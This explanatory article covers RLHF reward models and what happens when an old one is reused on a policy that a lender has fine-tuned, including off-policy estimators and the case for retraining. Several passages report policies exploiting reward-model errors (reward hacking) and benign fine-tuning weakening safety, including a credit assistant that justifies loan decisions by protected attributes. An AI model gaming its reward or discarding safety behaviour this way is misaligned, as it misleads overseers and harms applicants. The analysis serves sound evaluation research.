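# Reusing an old reward model on a language model that others have fine-tuned

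## What a reward model is, and why someone would reuse an old one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model, called the policy, to write responses that people prefer. A developer normally trains the reward model on responses from one particular policy, so difficulties arise when someone else later changes that policy.

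Suppose a developer trains a chat model, fits a reward model to people's judgements of its responses, and publishes both. A lender downloads the chat model and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on a few thousand of its own loan files, so that it can draft decision letters and answer applicants' questions. The developer's version is the original policy and the lender's version is the modified policy. Some months later, the lender's compliance staff or an outside auditor might want to check whether the modified policy still behaves well, and perhaps retrain it if it doesn't. The published reward model is free and ready to run, but it is stale, because nobody has updated it since the lender's changes.

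That person could retrain the reward model on new human judgements of the lender's outputs, use it unchanged, correct it without new judgements, or set it aside and restore the lost behaviour from the original policy. The right choice depends a good deal on what the reward model learned.

### How a developer builds one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard recipe, which comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts.

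Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from the SFT models. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI then took an SFT model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single score R.

The link between scores and pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of paired comparisons:

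$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

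The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks the same way as the label. Accuracy shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

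Two features of this loss matter when reusing the reward model. First, it depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for that prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. OpenAI fixed a zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Second, the loss constrains the model only on the pairs in the dataset. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that many different scoring functions fit any such dataset perfectly, and that almost all of them get people's preferences wrong somewhere else.

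The last stage trains the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is not the whole of the reward, though. Training maximises

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_SFT the model it started from. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure (in units called nats) of how far one policy's output distribution lies from another's. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

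Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave one reason for this penalty: it stops the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is their reward model. They warned that a policy very different from its starting point would cause a large distribution shift for the reward model, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it has to score.

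The penalty protects the lender much less than it protected the developer. RLHF on the modified policy normally measures distance from that policy, because training starts there. The penalty then keeps the policy close to the lender's outputs, which no contractor compared. Measuring from the original policy would restore the protection, but it would also penalize everything the lender's fine-tuning added.

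As a second safeguard, developers in practice repeat the whole cycle, so the reward model can learn from comparisons of newer outputs (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The lender's fine-tuning, however, happened outside that cycle.

### Why anyone would keep the old one

People reuse old reward models mostly because new comparisons are expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with delivery over six weeks and much of the early batches discarded. The lender probably can't build on the developer's comparisons either. Lambert knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams new to RLHF therefore use an existing reward model, or feedback from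 another AI model, instead of human data.

Another argument for reuse is that a reward model can be separated from the agent it trains. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning *what* to achieve separately from *how* to achieve it. One advantage they listed is that a developer can plug a more capable agent into the same setup. They did not propose freezing a reward model and giving it to strangers, though. In their scheme, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, so the reward model keeps learning too.

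Still, this can work. In *Rufus-Air*, a team at Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an open base model from the GLM family through eight stages without commissioning any new human annotation. For the final RLHF stage, they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model built on a different family, Qwen. Over that stage, the win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team put RLHF last because they considered the preference reward the easiest of their rewards to game and wanted to keep the policy's exposure to it short.

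### What the reward model has to get right

How much a reward model's staleness matters depends on its use. The least demanding use is estimating a policy's average quality by scoring a sample of its responses and taking the mean. OpenAI chose its final SFT model partly this way. Errors on single responses matter little if they cancel out in the mean, and if two policies answer the same prompts, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores drops out of the comparison.

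Averaging scores doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time. If the lender's fine-tuning had made every letter longer, a reward model with this bias toward longer text would give higher scores whether or not the letters had improved. Chaudhari and colleagues note more generally that an average score may be uninformative when the reward model is inaccurate on the responses being scored.

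Ranking responses requires more of a reward model than averaging their scores does. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. A bias that raises all N scores equally is harmless, but the reward model has to order individual responses correctly, and especially to get the top one right. One badly overrated response among sixteen can spoil the result, though it would have little effect on an average.

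Training is the most demanding use of a reward model. The policy changes in response to the scores, so the reward model must accurately score responses that did not exist when it was last checked. Training also makes the size of the gaps between scores matter, because PPO changes the policy more strongly in response to larger gaps.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this difference with a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling. It was a helpful but insufficient signal for PPO training, because performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. Amazon's result shows that training can succeed despite such a mismatch, although nobody knows what a matched reward model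 would have achieved. The lender has an advantage over Amazon here because its policy and the old reward model descend from the same SFT model.

### What the lender may have changed

Fine-tuning can upset a reward model in several ways, and they call for different responses.

Most obviously, the modified policy writes *new kinds of response*. The original policy wrote conversational replies, while the lender's version writes formal letters with reason codes and repayment tables. The reward model has to extrapolate to these, and may do so well or badly.

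Safety behaviour can shift in the same way, even when the fine-tuning data look harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After a single pass through the data, the share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later measured success rates of up to 85.7% for harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker safety after training on school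 maths problems, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take speech.

*SafeTune* (2026) includes a case study very close to the lender's situation, in which a credit-risk assistant was fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. The assistant's refusal rate fell by only 4 points on generic benchmarks. But it refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending, and 96% of its responses to them justified decisions by protected attributes such as sex or religion.

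A stale reward model won't necessarily give such responses low scores. If the original policy nearly always refused harmful requests, the developer's comparison data may contain few answers that complied with them. The labels may also favor helpfulness over harmlessness. For the InstructGPT training data, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it conflicted with other criteria, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only for the final evaluations.

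The lender may also have changed *what counts as a good response*. The developer's contractors liked a warm, full explanation, but the lender's lawyers want a short letter that states only the legally required reasons. The correct label for a response can reverse even when its text stays the same, so comparing the two policies' outputs won't reveal the problem. Someone has to supply the new standard, as labels or in writing.

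Then there is *selection for the reward model's mistakes*. The reward model is public, so the lender may have used it already. It might have run RLHF against it, or simply generated many draft letters, kept the top scorers and fine-tuned on those. Write the score of a response as S = Q + E, true quality plus the reward model's error. In ordinary distribution shift the lender picks its training data for reasons that have nothing to do with E. The errors may well grow, but nothing pushes them upwards in particular. When the lender selects on S, it selects on E as well. In the simplest case, where Q and E are independent, normally distributed and average zero,

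$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance in quality, then on average a fifth of any high score is error.

In that toy case, higher scores still go with better responses, but training hard against a reward model can reverse that relationship. In the summarisation project, human ratings of the summaries rose at first as training continued, then fell, until the reward model's scores correlated negatively with what people preferred.

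The usual checks are poor at detecting this. Accuracy on the developer's old held-out pairs will be as high as before, because those pairs don't include the exploiting responses. Reweighting the old pairs to resemble the new outputs (by importance weights, the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the old) has the same problem, since the original policy hardly ever wrote such responses. A high average score is some evidence of quality if the lender never used the reward model, but much weaker evidence if the lender trained against it. So before scoring any letters, the auditor should ask how the lender trained its model.

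## How a reward model's error grows when the policy changes

Suppose the auditor learns that the lender never used the reward model in training. The reward model's errors on the new letters then come from distribution shift alone. Statistical work on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how good a new policy is from data gathered under an old one, gives a fairly exact account of how such errors grow.

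Much of this work developed around problems like online advertising. A company has shown ads on its website under one rule and recorded the clicks. It wants to know how many clicks a different rule would earn, but it has no record of how users would react to ads they weren't shown. For the auditor, the old rule is the original policy, the ads are its responses, and the clicks are the developer's human judgements.

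### Three estimators

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three ways to do this. Let x be a prompt, y a response, q a person's rating of the response and R the reward model's score, with q and R both on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor has n rated old responses and N unrated new ones.

The *direct method* fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions over what the new policy does:

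$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{new}}$$

The auditor scores the lender's letters with the stale reward model and takes the mean. Statisticians call this method regression adjustment or imputation, as *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) notes. The estimate has little random noise, because the auditor can generate and score as many letters as it likes. Its bias is the reward model's average error on the new outputs. Dudík and colleagues point out that people fit the reward estimate without knowing the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly on outputs that policy never produces.

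*Importance sampling* uses no reward model. It takes the human ratings of old responses and reweights them:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, q_i, \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{old}}$$

If the modified policy produces a response three times as often as the original did, that response's rating gets a weight of three. With correct weights the estimate is unbiased, but a few very large weights can dominate it.

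The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted old ratings only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(q_i - R(x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The doubly robust estimator's bias is the average of the reward model's error multiplied by the relative error in the probabilities used to compute the weights. If every score is 0.2 too high and the probabilities are off by 10%, the bias is 0.02, compared with 0.2 for the direct method. The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias is zero if either the reward model or the probabilities are accurate.

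The auditor can run the fine-tuned language model, whereas work on advertising usually assumes that nobody can run the new policy. Generating text is cheap but grading it is expensive, as Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, so the auditor can generate any number of new letters and lacks only the ratings.

### Where the extra error comes from

Write Q for a response's true quality and e = R − Q for the reward model's error. The average error under the modified policy is a sum over responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by the old probability gives

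$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,e]$$

So the average error under the modified policy equals the average of weight times error under the original one. This holds as long as the original policy has a nonzero chance of writing anything the modified policy writes. Language models meet this condition in theory because their final layer gives every token a probability above zero, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They apply the same weights to the reward model's training loss.

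The weights average 1 under the old policy, so the change in average error has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(w, e)$$

Fine-tuning raises the reward model's average error only if the responses it makes more common tend to be ones the reward model overrates. For example, a lender could fine-tune its model to write in a very different style without changing the average error, provided the reward model's errors are unrelated to style.

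The auditor doesn't know the error of each response, but the developer may have published a typical error on held-out data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns that into a worst case:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}$$

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on old data. The first measures how unevenly the new policy has redistributed probability.

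Here is a small invented case, with only three types of response:

| Response type | Old probability | New probability | Weight w | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain letter | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Polished letter giving the wrong reason | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average error is 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.044 under the original policy and 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.50 under the modified one. The reward model has not changed. It always overrated polished letters that gave the wrong reason, but the original policy rarely wrote them. The mean score rises from 0.77 to 0.84, so the lender's fine-tuning looks like a small improvement, even though true average quality has dropped from 0.73 to 0.34.

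E[w²] is the sum of each new probability squared divided by the old probability. It is about 18.2, almost all of it from the third row. The root-mean-square error on old data is 0.125, so the bound is √18.2 × 0.125, or about 0.53. The actual error of 0.50 is close to this worst case because the errors in the table are roughly proportional to the weights, and Cauchy-Schwarz becomes an equality when they are exactly proportional.

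Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the same inequality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and call E[w²] the coverage coefficient. They also prove a lower bound, which applies to any procedure for picking good responses with an imperfect reward model whose root-mean-square error on the original policy's outputs is fixed. For any coverage coefficient from 16 up to the largest possible, there is some case in which the procedure falls short of a better policy by at least a quarter of the Cauchy-Schwarz product. In general, then, no way of using the old scores can remove the coverage factor without further knowledge of where the errors lie.

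RLHF with a KL penalty keeps the coefficient finite. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the best policy under the penalty changes no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(maximum/β). This cap can still be very large. With a maximum of 1 and β at 0.05, it is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on loan letters has no such cap.

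E[w²] also determines how useful the old ratings are. Their effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about n/E[w²]. In the example, 1,000 old ratings carry about as much information as 55 new ones. This is because only about 20 of the old ratings cover the third type, which makes up 60% of what the modified policy writes.

The effective sample size can be high even when the sample contains nothing about most of the new outputs. If the auditor had only 20 old labels, the chance that none of them was a wrong-reason letter would be 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. In that case all the weights would be 0.29 or 0.71, and the effective sample size would be 16 of 20. The one remaining warning sign would be that the weights average 0.41 when they should average 1. Many practitioners remove this sign by dividing by the sum of the weights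 to reduce noise.

### Why long responses defeat the weights

A real response is a sequence of tokens rather than one of three types, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That makes w a product too, so small differences compound. Suppose fine-tuning moved the policy by an average of 0.05 nats per token, which means the tokens it now writes are typically about 5% more likely than before. Most readers wouldn't notice this change, but over a 400-token letter the KL divergence adds up to 20 nats.

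Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of old samples needed is roughly exp(KL). For 20 nats that is about 5 × 10⁸. The intuition is simple enough. A typical letter from the modified policy has a log weight near 20, so the original policy writes it e²⁰ times less often, and someone sampling from the original policy would wait about that long to see it. Their theorem covers both sides of the threshold. With n = exp(KL + t) samples, the expected error is at most

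$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\log w > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big)}\right)$$

where f is the quantity to average, ‖f‖ is its root-mean-square size under the new policy, and the probability is for a response drawn from the new policy. With far fewer than exp(KL) samples, the weights will very probably average well below 1, as they did with the 20 labels above.

The threshold isn't sharp. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) treats "many more than exp(KL)" as a shorthand, since the theorem's error terms depend on how much log w varies. To bring the e^(−t/4) term down to 0.1, n has to be 10,000 times exp(KL), though Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their upper bounds may be loose. These details matter little to the auditor, who has no realistic way to get even half a billion labelled letters.

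*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds E[w²] and can fall short of it by any amount, because averaging the logarithm of the weights reduces the influence of rare, huge ones. In the three-type example, exp(KL) is 5.6 and E[w²] is 18.2. For the 400-token letter, E[w²] is at least 5 × 10⁸, and its square root is at least 22,000. With the same old error of 0.125, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound would allow an average error above 2,700 on a scale from 0 to 1, so for long responses, good accuracy on the old data guarantees nothing about accuracy on the new data.

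That limits what can be guaranteed, but the actual error may still be small, because a reward model's error probably depends on a few features of a response, such as its length, its tone and whether it refuses, and hardly at all on the exact string of tokens. If the error is the same for every response of a given type, only the change in the type's frequency matters, which is why the table needed only three rows. A lender's new letterhead and reason codes could account for most of those 20 nats and add nothing to the error. However, the auditor doesn't start with a list of the right types.

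Landesberg and Narayan tried a shortcut of this kind. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and collected responses from five policies. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy told to be unhelpful. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave the cheap scores, and GPT-5 stood in for human raters.

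With raw weights, the effective sample size was under 1% for every policy that differed from the old one. Even for an identical copy it was 26%, where it should have been nearly 100%, so the computed probabilities were themselves unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights into a function of the judge's score, which amounts to treating the score as the response's type. This raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the old policy seldom writing the kind of response that the new policies often write. The region they defined to hold 90% of a new policy's responses held only 19% to 49% of the old policy's.

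The direct method did far better on the same prompts. Averaging raw judge scores over fresh responses ordered 91% of pairs correctly, and mapping those scores onto GPT-5's ratings while adjusting for response length raised that to 94%. The doubly robust estimator also reached 94%, so adding the weighted old data did not help.

Importance weights remain practical when someone has changed the policy by a simple known rule, which is not the case for fine-tuning on loan files. Best-of-N sampling is such a rule. A response that outscores a fraction F of the original policy's responses has weight N·F^(N−1), which never exceeds N. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) uses this to build a doubly robust estimator that needs only samples to rank against, not token probabilities. Even so, E[w²] is about N/2, so at N = 256 a thousand old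 labels are only about as informative as eight fresh ones.

### What a few fresh labels buy

If old ratings can't be made to represent new outputs, the obvious remedy is to rate some new outputs. The auditor doesn't need many, because the reward model can still do part of the work. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the recipe. Score a large number N of new responses, have people rate a random handful m of them, and subtract the average error found in the handful:

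$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(R(x_j, y_j) - q_j\big)$$

The first term averages to true quality plus the reward model's mean error, and the second averages to the mean error, so their difference is an unbiased estimate of true quality however bad the reward model is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this holds for any number of labels when each rating is a pass or a fail. The formula is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1, because the rated responses come from the policy under evaluation. It also works if the lender trained against the reward model, because the fresh ratings capture whatever errors that training exploited.

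In the three-type example, the auditor scores 10,000 of the lender's letters and gets a mean of 0.84. People then rate 100 of them, and suppose the mix matches the true proportions: 20 conversational answers, 20 plain letters and 60 polished letters with the wrong reason. The average error in the hundred is 0.50, so the corrected estimate is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34, which is the true value. In practice the mix will vary, and the 95% interval is

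$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-q)}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{N}}$$

which here is about ±0.07, if raters agree with one another perfectly.

The auditor would have got a narrower interval, ±0.06, by ignoring the reward model and averaging the same hundred ratings. The reward model in this example ranks the letters in nearly the reverse order of their quality, so including its scores only adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the reward model's contribution by a factor λ, estimated from the data, so that a poor predictor counts for little. If the reward model instead overrated all the letters by a similar amount, with errors scattered by only 0.1 around their mean, the same hundred ratings would give ±0.02. Matching that with ratings alone would take more than 800. So an old reward model reduces the number of ratings needed when its errors on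 the new outputs are consistent, even if they are large.

The labels must come from the modified policy. Correcting with the developer's old labels would subtract 0.044 and give an estimate of 0.80. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used an AI judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions, and measured the judge's quality as the rate at which it passed right answers minus the rate at which it passed wrong ones. With Mistral Large as the judge, this difference was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying one model's correction to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

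A reasonable argument for reusing an old reward model is that its error rates might depend only on whether an answer is really good. When Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of good answers in the labelled set, a correction built on the judge's error rates stayed within 0.007 of the truth, while their own correction was off by up to 0.14. For the lender, the argument holds only if the reward model passes bad loan letters exactly as often as it used to pass bad chat replies, which seems a lot to assume without checking.

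Landesberg and Narayan fitted their mapping from scores to ratings on the old policy alone, then tested whether its average error was zero on each of the others. The mapping passed for the identical copy, the new system prompt and the larger model, but it overstated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31 on average. They suggest using 50 to 200 labels per policy for this test. It is worth running even when the ranking of policies looks right, because the 95% intervals built on raw scores missed the true value in all 50 of their repeated trials.

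### Errors that cancel, and a change that weights can't reach

All of this concerns averages. When a reward model ranks responses to a single prompt, its errors matter less in one way, because an error shared by every response cancels. This happens in the Bradley-Terry loss, in best-of-N sampling, and in reinforcement learning when the algorithm subtracts the average score for the prompt.

Errors that differ between responses do not cancel. In the three-type example, the reward model ranks the polished letter with the wrong reason above both alternatives. Two independent draws form such a misranked pair 4% of the time under the original policy and 48% of the time under the modified policy. Fresh labels of the kind just described don't help, because subtracting 0.50 from every score corrects the mean but leaves the order of the letters unchanged.

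Reweighting is also harder for pairs because, as Ackermann and colleagues show, a pair's weight is the product of the two responses' weights. In the example, E[w²] rises from 18.2 to 331, and 1,000 old preference pairs are worth about three new ones. For a pair of 400-token letters, the divergence is 40 nats.

Their derivation also contains an assumption that is easy to read past. A labelled pair's probability includes the chance that people prefer one response to the other. That term appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, and it cancels only if people's preferences are the same before and after. If the lender's lawyers want short letters where the developer's contractors liked full explanations, the error that matters splits in two:

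$$R - Q_{\text{lender}} = (R - Q_{\text{developer}}) + (Q_{\text{developer}} - Q_{\text{lender}})$$

The old labels carry information about only the first bracket, so no weighting of them can recover the second. Fresh ratings capture both only if the raters apply the lender's standard. Ratings from the developer's contractors would correct only the first bracket, however many the auditor bought.

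## The case for retraining the reward model on the modified policy's outputs

Subtracting an average error from an old reward model's scores can't change how it ranks responses. Changing the ranking requires retraining the reward model, which many developers think should happen whenever the policy changes. They argue that the reward model learned to tell better responses from worse ones only among those the earlier policy wrote, so there is little reason to trust it on any others. In their view, the lender should sample pairs of letters from its modified policy, ask people which letter in each pair is better, and train the reward model on their answers.

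Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, argue plainly for retraining, partly because they tried the alternative. They trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models, then tested it on pairs written by their own language model. It agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A breakdown by length suggests that most of what carried over to the new policy was a preference for longer responses. On summaries from their own model, a reward model trained on other models' responses ranked 72% of pairs correctly when the better response was longer, and 34% when it was shorter. On held-out pairs from its own training dataset, the figures were 78% and 59%. A reward model that favors length would be a poor fit for a lender whose lawyers prefer short letters.

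Fresh pairs also cover far more of the reward model's current mistakes. In the three-type example, 100 random pairs from the modified policy would contain more comparisons between a polished letter with the wrong reason and something better than 1,000 pairs from the original policy would. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the coverage of a fixed dataset limits how efficiently RLHF can learn from it.

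### Anthropic's weekly updates

The best early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Reward models trained on the helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated overall, meaning that a given gap between two scores predicted people's choices about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. But accuracy fell when the team looked only at pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, and it kept falling as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores.

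They also split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed early on, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training gave higher scores. This test can miss mistakes that both reward models share.

Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of high-scoring replies in the data, so they used "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its replies, and mixed the new comparisons with the old ones. They then trained a new reward model on the mixture and a new policy against that reward model. They repeated this cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks, which produced 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons. The existing data contained 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and 52,000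 from best-of-N sampling.

They compared the resulting policies by converting crowdworkers' choices into Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The online policy clearly beat those trained on the older, static data. But it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy with a reward model based on about 44,000 of the initial comparisons, and another with a reward model based on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between initial, best-of-N and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

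This is good evidence that newer comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones, but the newness of the replies may not fully explain the result. Only a third of the winning mixture came from RLHF policies. Each run took some of its training prompts from its own comparison data, so the prompts differed too. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their crowdworkers got better at the job during the project.

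An appendix to the paper reports that, as RLHF went on, the reward model's scores predicted a much larger gain in Elo than crowdworkers' choices showed. A significant part of this discrepancy disappeared when the team used the same reward model to score the conversations that crowdworkers had judged. The scores recorded in training were for single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the policies under comparison had written all the earlier replies as well. Much of what looked like a policy exploiting its reward model therefore came from a shift in the conversations, and scoring the right ones reduced the discrepancy without any retraining. Before paying for a new reward model, the lender should check that it is scoring replies to the questions its own applicants ask.

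Two other results in the paper suggest that a reward model remains useful further from its training data than the strongest version of this view implies. Policies more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter models still improved under reward models trained almost entirely on the large models' replies, although training the small policies was less stable. Anthropic also applied RLHF for ordinary helpful and harmless conversation to models it had already fine-tuned on Python code, and those models became better at programming.

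### Meta's weekly batches

Meta made the cycle routine on a much larger scale. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, report collecting 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected pairs from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat, explaining that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". They cited earlier work for this claim and did not measure the degradation themselves.

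Touvron and colleagues wanted their reward model to learn preferences about Llama 2-Chat's outputs specifically, but they kept other organisations' comparisons in the training data. They saw no harm from this data and thought it might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. Retraining on new outputs therefore doesn't require discarding the old comparisons.

On Meta's own helpfulness test pairs, its reward model chose the response annotators preferred in 63.2% of cases, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and 53.8% for an open reward model from the Open Assistant project. This fits the view that a reward model is more accurate on outputs like those it was trained on. But some of the advantage may instead come from learning the guidelines Meta gave its annotators.

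A reward model's accuracy can fall on newer outputs simply because the choices have become harder, even if it was trained on such outputs. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, was 74% accurate on the initial pairs, 70% on the best-of-N pairs and 67% on the online pairs. At Meta, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure" as the policy improved. Meta's helpfulness reward model got 54.7% of such pairs right, compared with 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better". Anyone testing whether an old reward model is stale therefore has to compare it with a retrained one on the *same* new pairs.

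Touvron and colleagues also wanted the two models to have the same information, so they started each reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model. They warned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. The lender's fine-tuning creates such a mismatch. If its policy has learned the current reason codes from the loan files, a reward model built from the older checkpoint may be unable to tell a real code from an invented one.

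### Current practice

Developers who keep improving a product still normally refresh the reward model regularly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a process in which teams repeatedly update preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) counts the Claude and Llama series among the systems that have validated the approach. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) extends it to agents by jointly training an agent and a critic that writes advice for it.

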